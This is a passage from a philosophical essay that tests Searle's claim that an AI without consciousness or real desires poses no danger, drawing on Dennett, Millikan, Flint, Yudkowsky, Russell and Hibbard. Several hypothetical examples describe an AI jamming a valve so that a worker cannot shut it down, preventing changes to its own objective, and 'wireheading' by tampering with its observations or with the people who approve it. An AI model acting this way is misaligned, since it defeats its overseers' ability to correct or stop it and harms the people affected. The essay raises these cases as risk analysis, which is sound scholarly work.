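Lerchner starts from the same picture of implementation as Chalmers. A physical state *p* changes into *p′*, an abstract state *A* changes into *A′*, and a mapping *f* connects them, so that *f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p′*) = *A′*. Lerchner argues that *f* can't be in the machine and must be in the mind of what he calls a mapmaker, a living agent with experiences. A transistor may settle at five volts on its own, but somebody has to decide that this state and the slightly different ones near it count as the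 same symbol. When a voltage drifts from 2.0 to 2.1, the circuit physically changes but the computation doesn't, because the mapmaker has chosen to ignore the difference.

Lerchner thinks this defeats Piccinini too. He imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages, which we could read as a melody, as the same melody backwards or as a stream of share prices. He argues that only a mapmaker, who assigns meanings to the voltages, can settle which it is. He holds that the same applies to neural networks, because they run on numbers that the hardware stores as strings of discrete symbols.

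From this he concludes that computation depends on consciousness. Physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts from their experience, and they then assign symbols to those concepts, which makes computation possible. If computation needs a conscious mapmaker, he argues, it can't be what produces consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026), which places him in a tradition with Searle, states the first step of this argument: "Computation does not happen in nature; it is described of nature". It adds that neither he nor Searle restricts consciousness to living things.

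Lerchner spells out Searle's idea more fully than Searle did, but the argument has weaknesses. The melody device takes no input, and Chalmers had already conceded that we can read almost anything into such a machine. The gate is a better example for Lerchner's purposes, and it allows far fewer readings. His order of dependence also requires that only a being with experiences can have concepts. He allows that a program can sort red things from others, but says that without the experience of red it has only found a dense region in a space of numbers. People who think that a mind is a matter of organization deny this. *Computation Enables Action*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls it absurd to think that machine consciousness is impossible, since there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner could accept this, because he rules out only a machine that is conscious by virtue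 of its program.

Even if describing a chip as computing depends on an observer, it doesn't follow that the program can't affect whether the chip is conscious. Lerchner argues that if a chip running a program were conscious, it would have to be conscious because of its material, whatever program it ran. But loading a different program changes the voltages in the chip and what they do next. He hasn't shown that these physical differences could never determine whether the chip is conscious.

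### What the gate switches on

Lerchner points out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and that it would switch in the same way if its symbols referred to nothing. Searle held the same view. He said in 1990 that without an interpreter there is "no computation, just an electronic circuit". In a passage from the 2014 review, quoted by New Savanna, he calls the transitions in a computer's electronic states "absolute or observer independent".

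Suppose the output wire of the gate in the table controls a pump that starts when the voltage is high. Both inputs go high, and the pump starts. Someone who reads high as 1 will say the gate received two 1s, and someone who reads high as 0 will say it received two 0s. They disagree about what the gate computed, and P1 may well be right that nothing in the circuit determines who is right. But the water rises to the same height under either reading, and would do so with no observer present.

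The paperclip machine is a very large number of such gates wired to factories. Searle could say of its numbers what he said of Deep Blue's symbols, that they might just as well stand for baseball plays. Reading them that way doesn't change which voltages reach the motors, and the iron ore still goes into the furnace.

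## What it takes to have a goal

P2 is the premise that desires exist regardless of what anyone else thinks, and that only a being capable of consciousness can have them. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a desire, because people use "want" in at least three different ways. A thirsty woman wants water and can feel that she does. A chess program may feel nothing, but it chooses its moves by scoring positions several moves ahead, so something inside it represents an outcome and guides its play. People also say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, based only on seeing the temperature return to 20 after somebody opens a window.

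Only the woman has a desire in Searle's sense, but Bostrom's argument requires just a goal, and keeping a room at 20 degrees is a simple one.

### The thirsty lawn

Searle gave P2 little support in his review of Bostrom, but he had defended it at length in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). There he compares three sentences. In the first, a man says that he is very thirsty because he has had nothing to drink all day. In the second, he says that his lawn is thirsty because it has had no water for a week. In the third, he says that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" in French.

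A thirsty man has a real mental state that includes a desire to drink. Searle calls the aboutness of this state intrinsic intentionality, meaning real intentionality that a mind has without anyone else's help. French words for thirst really are about thirst too, but only because French speakers use them that way, so their intentionality is derived. A lawn that needs water has neither kind. People can call it thirsty because a person in its condition would be, but Searle calls this "as-if" intentionality, which he insists is not a kind of intentionality at all. He is happy to say that his thermostat perceives a change in temperature or that his carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture, as long as nobody takes it literally.

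Searle thinks that rejecting these distinctions leads to an absurd result. Everything follows laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity, and we can describe any regularity as an attempt to do something. For example, we can say that a dropped stone is trying to reach the centre of the earth because it wants to be there, and that it follows the rule *s* = ½*gt*² on the way. If such descriptions were literally true, everything in the universe would have a mind.

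The stone example shows that there must be a line between wanting something and behaving as if one wanted it, but it doesn't show where that line is. Searle admits that he isn't sure what to say about fleas and grasshoppers. Like his spell-checker, the stone is also a poor guide to chess programs.

### Desires outside awareness

Most of what a person wants is not on her mind at any given moment, so Searle has to explain what makes an unconscious desire mental. He contrasts his belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with the fatty coating on his nerve fibres. When he isn't thinking about the tower, he is unaware of both. He assumes that his brain needs the coating to think, but only the belief is a mental state. His connection principle explains the difference by holding that a state can be mental only if it is the sort of thing that could be conscious. A particular desire still meets this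 condition even if injury or repression keeps it permanently out of a person's awareness.

One of Searle's examples is a man whom a hypnotist has told to crawl around on the floor after the trance. The man does so and explains that he may have lost his watch. Searle accepts that the man unconsciously intends to obey the hypnotist. But while the man is unaware of this, the only thing in his head that the word "intention" can refer to is a state of his brain. Searle counts that state as an intention because it can produce the conscious thought, much as we call a substance poison even when nobody has swallowed it.

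Searle's argument for the principle depends on our wanting things under some descriptions and not others. A man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, though the same glass would satisfy both desires. Searle argues that behaviour can't determine which of the two he wants, because anybody looking for water is also looking for H₂O. Asking him doesn't help, since we would first have to know what he means by each word. A description of his neurons doesn't mention water under either name. Yet a sleeping man's desire is still for water and not for H₂O, and while he sleeps the desire consists only of neurons. The only solution Searle can see is that these neurons can cause a conscious thought that is definitely about water.

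Searle considers two objections to the principle. In the first, everyone who wants water has a certain pattern in the brain, but a few people with the pattern look for water and could never become conscious of wanting it. Searle replies that their pattern is still of the kind that causes the conscious desire, so something must be blocking that desire. This reply makes the principle very hard to refute, because he could say the same of any creature whose brain was enough like ours. The second objection, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that there might be a zombie with desires but no consciousness. Searle answers that nothing about the zombie would determine whether it wanted water or H₂O, and that a desire must be for something definite.

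Searle's argument is weak on what consciousness adds. If facts about neurons can't make a desire definite, it isn't obvious why their power to cause a conscious thought would, since that power is also a fact about neurons. Searle has to say that the conscious thought is definite in itself. He treats this as obvious from our own experience and doesn't explain how it happens.

### What it pays to predict

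Daniel Dennett, who argued with Searle about the mind for decades, began by asking when it is useful to say that something wants something. Someone playing against a chess computer can try to predict its next move from the physical state of its circuits, but this would take far too long. She can work through its program, if she has a copy, but this is also slow. Or she can assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will make the best move available. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted well in this way really does have beliefs and desires, so a chess computer really wants to win if assuming that it does is a good way to predict its moves.

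Dennett replies that saying a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth predicts nothing that the law of gravity doesn't already predict. But an opponent who has no idea how a chess program works can still predict that it will take an undefended queen, by assuming that it wants to win.

But this seems to make the program's desires depend on who is playing against it, and in his early work Dennett said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. He later put more weight on the patterns that make the strategy succeed. In his essay "True Believers", an Earthling overhears a telephone call and predicts that a man will soon drive home with a bottle of wine. A Martian who has no concept of what people want makes the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle, and would find the Earthling's success miraculous. In a passage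 that *The intentional stance* quotes, Dennett says that human affairs contain patterns that assert themselves "with great vigor", absorbing all sorts of physical disturbances. The man could have taken another road or gone to another shop and still have come home with the wine.

Searle had heard the argument and was not persuaded. He quotes a pharmacology journal that calls the gastrointestinal tract "a highly intelligent organ" and credits it with a highly developed ability to make decisions. He challenges readers to try, in real life, to suppose that the gut's decisions are no different from the brain's.

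Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, and some of his allies thought this went too far. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that attributing a want should group behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just that behaviour, so a physiologist would have no reason to group it together, but saying that the animal wants food does. A thermostat closes a switch when the room gets cold, and one simple mechanical explanation covers every case, so saying that it wants something adds nothing. This seems a sensible limit on the word, though it makes wanting a matter of degree, and Searle thought that a system either really had such a state or didn't.

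### Purposes with a history

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske explained purposes by their history. Millikan holds, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why it exists. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. In the same way, a desire for water has the function of helping an animal get water. Dretske relied on learning. When a rat gets food by pressing a lever, the food helps explain why the sight of the lever now makes the rat press it. Selection and learning happen whether or not anyone observes them. If either account is right, desires are observer-independent, as P2 claims, but they don't need consciousness.

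Searle thinks such accounts fail. He asks what his belief that Flaubert was a better novelist than Balzac would look like in terms of natural selection. He also denies that anything in nature has a function until we assign it one. The heart pumps blood, this keeps people alive, and we care about staying alive, so we say that the heart is *for* pumping. If we cared only about the thumping noise, he says, we would have a completely different idea of the heart's function and of heart disease. He credits Darwin with removing purpose from biology. People used to say that a plant turns its leaves to the sun because it wants to survive. In fact a hormone called auxin turns the leaves, and plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive as a result.

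Searle's example of the heart supports his argument less than he thought. When a person's blood pressure falls, nerves make the heart beat faster and the blood vessels tighten, which brings the pressure back up. If a thick coat muffles the sound of the heart, nothing in the body makes it beat louder. Searle would be right to say that only we think it good for the person to stay alive. But the body corrects for lost pressure and not for lost noise, and it did so before anyone took an interest in hearts.

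The historical accounts also have a problem, because they can attribute goals to one thing and deny them to another that behaves similarly. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble an exact copy of a living man. The copy has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's account it wants nothing, even while it reaches for a glass of water. That may be the right way to use the word "want", but it doesn't help predict what the copy will do. Programmers wrote most of Deep Blue's scoring function, whereas some later chess programs learned to score positions by playing against themselves. Dretske's account might give the later programs something like purposes and deny them to Deep Blue, though either would capture a queen left undefended.

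### The torpedo and the clock

Engineers had a definition of purpose that required neither a history nor a mind. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a goal.

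In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow count behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else in space or time. Many machines fail this test. A roulette wheel is designed to be random. A clock is useful to its owner, but its hands are not moving towards a final state. A gun can be fired at nothing in particular. But they call a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

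Rosenblueth and colleagues explain the difference by negative feedback, in which the distance still to go controls what a machine does next. In the simplest heat-seeking missile, a sensor in the nose measures the angle between the missile's heading and the hottest thing in view, and the fins turn the missile to reduce that angle. If the aircraft swerves, the angle grows again and the missile turns after it. More advanced machines aim ahead of a moving target, as a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Feedback can also make a machine overshoot at every correction, so that it swings more and more widely and misses. They noticed the same thing in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further from side to side as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

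A pilot can sometimes escape a heat-seeking missile by dropping a flare that burns hotter than the engines. The missile follows the flare, which shows that its goal was to reach a hot object, not an aircraft. So behaviour can reveal a lot about a machine's goal if we observe the machine in enough different situations. No behavioural test could distinguish a search for water from a search for H₂O, which is why Searle appeals to consciousness. But that also means the difference can't affect what the searcher does.

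The words "may be interpreted" in the 1943 definition seem to make purpose depend on an observer, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the definition is vague. They add that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who picks up a glass of water chooses to drink and doesn't choose which muscles to contract. Their requirement that the goal itself give off signals is a more serious problem. An aircraft gives off heat, but an unbuilt house gives off no signals, and builders can still achieve the goal of building it.

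### Coming back to the target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, called its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so after a disturbance. One of the main examples is a group of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. The contents of the chamber will move towards an arrangement that includes the house, and if somebody removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. The system is the whole contents of the chamber, so nobody has to decide which part does the optimizing. The definition doesn't mention wants, and Flint leaves aside whether optimization requires intentions.

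Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x* = 1, and looks for the lowest point of the function (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² = 2. The slope of this function is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), which is −4 at the first guess. The program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from *x*, which gives 1.004, and repeats this until the slope is almost zero and *x* is about 1.41421. If somebody changes *x* to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program gradually returns to the same answer. Most programs would crash or produce nonsense if someone overwrote a variable like that.

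Flint lets the program start from any number that the computer can store, which is too wide a range. If someone changes *x* to −1, the program ends up at −1.41421. At 0 the slope is 0, so it stops there. At 100 it overshoots by more each time, like the badly adjusted machine that swings past its target. Flint says that every basin has an edge, but the edge of this one is closer than his example suggests.

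Many things fail the definition. If somebody nudges a moving billiard ball, the balls come to rest in different places. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that escapes. A ball in a valley meets the definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. Flint treats the ball alone as a weak case of optimization and the ball with the robot as a stronger one, so the difference between Searle's stone and a machine with a goal is one of degree.

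The robot is also much easier to redirect. Sending the ball to a different place would require reshaping the valley, whereas a tiny change to the robot's code, such as reversing a sign, could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, and it would get around obstacles just as well.

### Ten switches

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a way to put a number on how much a system has achieved. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst and asks what share of them are at least as good as the one that came about. The optimization power, in bits, is

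−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes).

Suppose ten switches control a door, and each can be up or down. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings opens it. A machine that finds that setting has hit one outcome in 1,024 and scores 10 bits. If two settings opened the door, finding either one would score 9 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

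The score depends on the ranking. Suppose the owner wants the door shut and ranks every other setting above the one that opens it. The machine does the same thing as before but scores 0, because all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as the one it produced. The score also depends on what would have happened anyway. If five of the switches have rusted in the right position, setting the rest at random would open the door one time in 32, so opening it scores only 5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, assumes both a set of preferences and a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if nobody acts.

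A high score isn't always a sign that something was optimizing. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay points out that if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of only 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was present.

### Who chooses the target?

Anyone can produce a high score by choosing the ranking of outcomes after seeing the result. If somebody flips a coin thirty times, there is a ranking that puts that exact string of heads and tails first, and by that ranking the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore asks that a description of a system's goal take fewer words than listing the facts it lets us predict. We don't need to say that a coin wants to land heads if we can say that it always lands heads. It makes sense to talk of optimization when we can predict where a system's steps will lead but can't predict the steps in detail. Yudkowsky grants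 that the result of this test depends on what the observer knows. A powerful enough mind might treat human brains as moving parts and have no use for the idea that people want things.

Searle could use this as strong support for his argument. If people supply the ranking, and it is useful only because of what they can't calculate, then a machine's goal looks as observer-relative as money.

The logic gate is a closer comparison, because people could choose how to read it, but only from the few readings that its circuit allowed. We likewise choose which target to ask about, but our choice doesn't make the system tend towards it. For example, a heating system with a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and burns gas every winter, but it tends towards the temperature rather than towards burning gas. The boiler stays off when the sun warms the room and burns more gas than usual when someone opens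 a window. The amount of gas varies in whatever way keeps the temperature the same, and it would do so even if nobody had ever thought about heating.

We still have to choose how to measure the space of possible states, which affects how small a target is, and which target to name, since a room that tends towards 20 degrees also tends towards the range from 15 to 25. We also have to decide where the system ends and how long it must keep going, because every boiler breaks down eventually. *Defining optimization*, part of a research wiki, treats an exact definition as an open problem and warns that even a good one might not let us tell in practice whether a given system qualifies. This uncertainty matters for borderline cases like the ball in the valley, but it gives no reason to doubt that a missile which corrects for every turn of an aircraft is heading for it.

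### Five cases

The table separates the three things that people call wanting. The desire column gives Searle's judgments about these cases, which most people would share.

| Case | Desire that could be conscious | State that stands for an outcome and guides action | Tendency to reach an outcome despite disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | The temperature setting, in a minimal way | Yes, but by only one means |
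| Heat-seeking missile | No | Registers the direction of the heat, but needs no picture of a hit | Yes, until it runs out of fuel or follows a flare |
| Chess program | No | Yes, scores for positions it hasn't reached | Yes, against weaker opponents, but only at chess |
| Plant | No | None needed to explain how its leaves turn | Yes, and a tree may regrow from its stump |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Often |

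A system can be strong in one of the three and weak in another. A thermostat's setting represents the outcome, while the missile, though far more dangerous, can work by just reducing an angle. Among the non-conscious cases, the tree ranks highest in the last column. Flint wrote in 2020 that no machine could gather resources as flexibly as a tree or recover from such severe damage. That claim is consistent with Searle's account of auxin, which explains how a plant can do part of this without wanting anything.

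Searle disagrees with Millikan and Dretske about what makes a state represent something. He can accept that a thermostat's setting stands for 20 degrees because people marked the dial, just as a French sentence can be about thirst because people gave it that meaning. Millikan and Dretske think that a state with the right history can represent something without people giving it a meaning, so a machine that learned might have such states. But the thermostat works the same way under either theory. If somebody rubs the numbers off the dial, nobody can read the setting from it, but the boiler still comes on when the room drops below 20 degrees.

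Searle's objection to as-if states does not apply to the last column. He says that such states are not real, so they have no causal powers and "explain nothing". This is a fair criticism of the lawn's thirst, but the tendency to return to a target is something that a mechanism really does. One of Searle's own examples shows this. When a car goes over a bumpy road, a reflex moves the driver's eyes in the opposite direction to the head to keep the image steady. Signals from the inner ear set it off, feedback corrects its errors, and it adapts if the driver puts on magnifying spectacles. Searle says that the reflex has no more intentionality than the movement of a plant's leaves, but he also says that it keeps the image stable and improves the driver's vision.

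Searle may be right that desires, in his full sense of the word, require consciousness (P2), but his case rests on a connection principle that his opponents have good reason to question. If P2 is true, a machine without consciousness has no desires, and any representations it has depend on the people who make or use it. Searle does not deny that such a machine can tend to reach an outcome despite obstacles, and Bostrom's argument requires only that tendency.

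## Whether a machine must really want harm in order to do it

P4 is the premise that a machine endangers us of its own accord only if it has real motives. A critic who rejects P4 can agree with Searle that computers have no desires and still worry that they might endanger us.

Searle's example of killer robots already shows that a machine without desires can be dangerous. To refute P4, a critic has to show that such a machine could cause a disaster that no person wanted. Some replies to Searle show this much better than others.

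### What Bostrom had already written

Bostrom had set consciousness aside before Searle raised it. He calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of a lemon). In a note later in the book, he adds that he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". Unlike Searle, he thinks it could, "but this seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book".

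Bostrom also replied directly but briefly to the review in *Science AMA Series*, a public question session on Reddit held while the issue was current. Asked whether Searle had represented him accurately, he said no. He thought that many philosophers had already refuted the Chinese Room, and he saw no need to do it again. Whether or not computers really compute, and superintelligent ones would really be intelligent, he wrote, "they could still be dangerous. (And dead really is dead.)" He also said that he didn't understand what consciousness requires of a computation well enough to have a strong view on whether AI could exist without it.

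The remark about being dead is fair in Searle's own terms, because a person's death isn't observer-relative even if a machine's computation is. But Searle never denied that a machine could kill, and Bostrom's short answer doesn't explain how a machine without motives would come to kill when nobody had told it to.

### Machines that only behave intelligently

Chalmers (2010) answered this objection in *The Singularity*, four years before Searle's review. He argues that machines at least as intelligent as people will probably exist within centuries, and he expects later machines to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. One of his reasons is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He knows Searle would object that the simulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers thinks this objection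 fails, but he also avoids it by defining "intelligence" in his argument purely in terms of behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs. If those outputs are superintelligent, they will transform the world whether or not there is a mind behind them.

In a later reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers adds that a reader who equates intelligence with understanding can make the same argument about understanding. Searle would reject that version because he denies that a program could produce understanding, but he has no such reason to reject the version about behaviour. The version about behaviour still doesn't refute P4, because a transformation can be good or bad, and Searle could say that any harm would come from the people using the machine.

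Hibbard notes that Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, even though nobody thinks a car wants to run people over. He expects far greater danger from computers that run the whole world economy and keep everyone constant company. He also warns of "wireheading", in which a machine finds a way to score well without doing its job. It may distort its own observations, or it may tamper with whatever approves its actions, which could mean altering people.

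Tampering is a better answer to P4 than the car example. Suppose a machine scores a point for every customer who reports being satisfied. It might score more points by drugging customers than by serving them well, even though neither the machine nor its builders wished them any harm.

Hibbard's main point has since become common in writing about AI risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper on states' duty to regulate AI, warns that a system with "no trace of consciousness may still be a threat". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls "Will AI Hate Humanity?" the wrong question.

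### A hundred units of water

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explains how a disaster could happen without anyone wanting it. In the passage that MIRI quotes, he says that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He uses "quality" to mean how good the expected outcome is according to some measure, which the designer presumably specifies. A machine can therefore make high-quality decisions in this sense even when the measure is bad, as the paperclip machine does.

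Suppose a machine runs a factory beside a river that holds 100 units of water. Each unit the machine uses makes 2 products, and the machine's score is the number of products. If it uses *u* units, it scores 2*u* and leaves 100 − *u* units in the river.

| Water used | Products made (the score) | Water left in the river |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 120 | 40 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 |

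Every extra unit of water raises the score, so the machine uses all 100, makes 200 products and leaves the river dry. If its builders require 40 units to stay in the river, it uses 60 and makes 120 products. It leaves exactly 40 units, because leaving one more would mean making 2 fewer products.

The builders might instead give the machine points for the water it leaves. At 1 point per unit, using all the water scores 200 and using none scores 100, so the river still runs dry. At 3 points per unit, using none scores 300, so the factory makes nothing. The machine switches from draining the river to idling the factory once the rate passes 2. The builders therefore have to value the river correctly, not just include it in the objective. Russell thought human values were at best very difficult to pin down.

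In the first case, we can say that the machine drains the river because it wants to make as many products as possible, or because it carries out the plan that makes the most products. Under either description, we would predict the same result, and the builders would prevent it by making the same change to the score. If Searle is right, the first description is literally false, but the machine still drains the river.

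So far, somebody could close the valve. But Russell, like Bostrom, expects any sufficiently capable system to keep itself running and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a worker will notice the falling river and close the valve when 50 units have gone. The machine's expected output is then ½ × 200 + ½ × 100 = 150 products. If it can jam the valve open by using 5 units of water, it will make 190 for certain. A machine that chooses the plan with the highest expected output will jam the valve.

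The machine's behavior would look like defiance to the worker. Unlike ordinary factory software, the machine has to be able to include the worker and the valve in its calculations, but it doesn't need feelings about either. Its aim may have been only that of its builders, who wanted products, but wanting products isn't wanting to harm anyone. P4 rules out this kind of danger, but Russell shows how it can arise.

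### Deep Blue and Knight Capital

Searle argued that Deep Blue didn't literally play chess because it wasn't conscious of anything. In its January 2015 reply, MIRI asked us to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush us. We would care which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at bringing them about, not whether it meets somebody's definition of a chess player.

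MIRI says Bostrom has in mind something like Deep Blue, but skilled at arranging physical things instead of chess pieces. It would need a different design, because it would have to learn the rules of each new environment. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on whether we call the outcomes it produces its "goals".

But somebody must have built the giant chessboard and given it a knight that crushes people, so Searle could treat it as another case of robots that a person has programmed to kill. MIRI's other example is harder for him to explain away because nobody wanted the result.

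On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made millions of automated trading decisions in 45 minutes. MIRI puts the loss at $440 million before tax, and the SEC, the US financial regulator, later put it at more than $460 million. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the firm's router, which sent orders to the market, contained discontinued code. While processing 212 small orders from retail customers, it sent out more than 4 million orders. Knight Capital traded more than 397 million shares and acquired several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions.

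This shows that automated decisions can do great damage even when neither the machine nor its owners have a motive to cause it. But the router only repeated a mistake very quickly. Unlike Bostrom's machine, it didn't plan anything and had no means of getting round a person who tried to stop it.

MIRI says that Bostrom's argument assumes that faulty code can have effects in the real world, that people could build a general version of Deep Blue, and that the fault wouldn't necessarily stop the machine from working. The Knight Capital case is good evidence for the claims about faulty code, since the router kept trading efficiently while doing the wrong thing, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone could build a general Deep Blue.

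Living things also do harm without malice. MIRI points out that an invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction just by being good at seizing limited resources. It need not hate them or have evolved to attack them. Davies's 2016 Nature article, *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*, gives the example of viruses, which have neither consciousness nor intelligence.

Davies also suggests why P4 is tempting. We construct our sentences unconsciously, but we associate complicated plans with deliberate thought, so we find it hard to imagine something taking over the world without consciously thinking about it. He says that the warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and others never mention consciousness, and that in news stories about AI threats the journalist is almost always the one who brings it up.

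### Desires with a z

Häggström grants the Chinese Room argument for the sake of discussion and uses different terms for machines. He borrows the prefix "z-", for "zombie", from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody. A zombie in this sense is a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. A z-desire is whatever structure in a machine produces the behaviour that a desire produces in a person.

His first example is a computer copy of a woman's brain. Searle allowed that such a copy could in principle behave just as she does. If the woman comes to want Manchester United to win the league, her copy comes to z-want it. If she comes to want to wipe out humanity, her copy comes to z-want that too.

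This example applies even to malice, which Searle said would have to be real for us to worry about it. The woman and her copy would tell the same lies and make the same preparations. Only the woman would hate anybody, but people would have to do the same things to stop either of them.

Häggström's second example is a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions by playing against itself. It might come to score certain pawn formations highly when both its rooks are on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns. It would then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer had told it to. On Searle's view, the program has only a z-desire to move them there and makes only z-choices. But the rooks still go to the c-file, so Häggström calls the prefix "utterly inconsequential".

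Searle can't dismiss z-desires as he dismissed a lawn's thirst, on the ground that as-if states explain nothing. The program contains numbers that make it favour doubled rooks, and changing them would send the rooks elsewhere. These numbers and the program's record of the board determine its moves. They can lead it to move a bishop out of the way first, or to find another route if its opponent blocks the c-file. A human player's desire to double her rooks can have the same effects. Searle can say that she is conscious of her desire, but that doesn't help her opponent predict where the rooks will go.

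Häggström then asks why a superintelligent paperclip machine couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity, given that a chess program can form one about its rooks. This is a bigger step than he suggests. A chess program chooses among moves that the rules allow, whereas the paperclip machine would have to predict how people would resist and make plans without a list of legal moves. A sceptic who doubts that anyone will ever build such a machine is doubting what it could do, and that doubt would be just as reasonable if the machine's desires were real.

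### Malice and misuse

Searle was attacking the idea of a malicious superintelligence, and he has a good case against it, since a program that only compares scores doesn't resent anybody. MIRI agrees that Bostrom isn't worried about a machine becoming conscious and learning to hate us. In his letter commending the review, the philosopher Colin McGinn praised what it said about information and computation, and the review could deserve that praise even if P4 were false.

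Readers who accept Searle's conclusion about safety tend to say that the real danger is people. Levine thinks computers are like our other tools, from carbon-burning fires to nuclear reactions, in that they threaten us only when we misuse them. He would rather we worried about the results of human behaviour, such as climate change and terrorism. Floridi makes a similar point in the title of his essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, where the initials stand for "Humanity At Large" and not for HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

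Bostrom's defenders can agree that misuse is a serious danger. Hibbard expects people to use superintelligent machines as tools to compete with one another, and to be careless about the risks because they are preoccupied with competing. But misuse supports P4 only if deliberate harm is the only kind we have to fear, and Levine's own examples suggest that it isn't. Terrorists want to hurt people, but people who burn coal almost always just want heat and electricity, and the warming is a side effect, like the dry river.

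Levine also says that if we change computers' instructions to keep ourselves in charge, they will be unaware of being subjugated and have "no objection to it". If an objection is a feeling, he is right. But suppose somebody plans to change the factory machine's score so that it leaves more water in the river. Letting this happen would mean fewer products, and so a lower score under the current scoring. If the machine can predict the change and easily prevent it, preventing it is the higher-scoring plan, and the machine can carry out that plan without feeling anything about the change.

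Searle's own example of killer robots weakens P4 further, because in it a conscious mind has to supply only the program. A murderer might write a program whose score is highest when nobody is left alive, but a careless engineer might accidentally do the same with a program that counts only paperclips. If both machines were capable enough, they would be equally deadly. To defend P4, Searle would have to show that only people who want to kill can write programs with deadly results, and he gives no argument for that.

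The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who is sceptical about superintelligence, offers a similar case in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the conversation that Russell was answering. He imagines cheap 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people, sent out either by teenagers or terrorists, or by a self-directed AI. Lanier sees no important difference between the two cases, since the drones would cause the trouble even if a random process directed them. He concludes that we should worry about controlling the drones and not about AI.

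Lanier's example also counts against P4, because if it makes no difference what directs the drones, it makes no difference whether the thing directing them has real motives. But he goes too far in including a random process. If the police block a street, a capable planner will send the drones down another one, but a random process won't. So it does matter what directs the drones, because some things do it much better than others.

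O'Gorman, in The Hedgehog Review, agrees with Searle that computers have no psychology but doesn't find this "very reassuring". He thinks a greater danger already exists, which is that people often behave as though computers had beliefs and desires.

### Would a conscious machine be more dangerous?

VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, imagines a magic wand that makes an AI conscious without making it more intelligent. The AI could do exactly what it could do before. VanRullen concludes that the risk of extinction depends directly on how intelligent a machine is, not on whether it is conscious. He quotes Russell's thought experiment in which someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy the human race. Learning that the program will also create consciousness makes "absolutely no difference" to the prediction.

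In Russell's example, the person has already worked out what the program will do, so learning whether it is conscious couldn't change the prediction. This shows that we can predict a disaster without mentioning consciousness, but it doesn't show that consciousness never affects what a machine does. VanRullen discusses two ways in which it might.

A conscious machine might feel empathy for people and so be less likely to harm them. VanRullen quotes Michael Graziano, who calls computers without this capacity "sociopaths" and considers it urgent to make them conscious. Davies also thinks a conscious superintelligence might be less dangerous, since feeling what others feel restrains people from immoral behaviour. If they are right, the lack of consciousness that Searle finds reassuring might make a machine more dangerous. But many conscious people have been cruel, and VanRullen notes that empathy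 probably takes more than consciousness.

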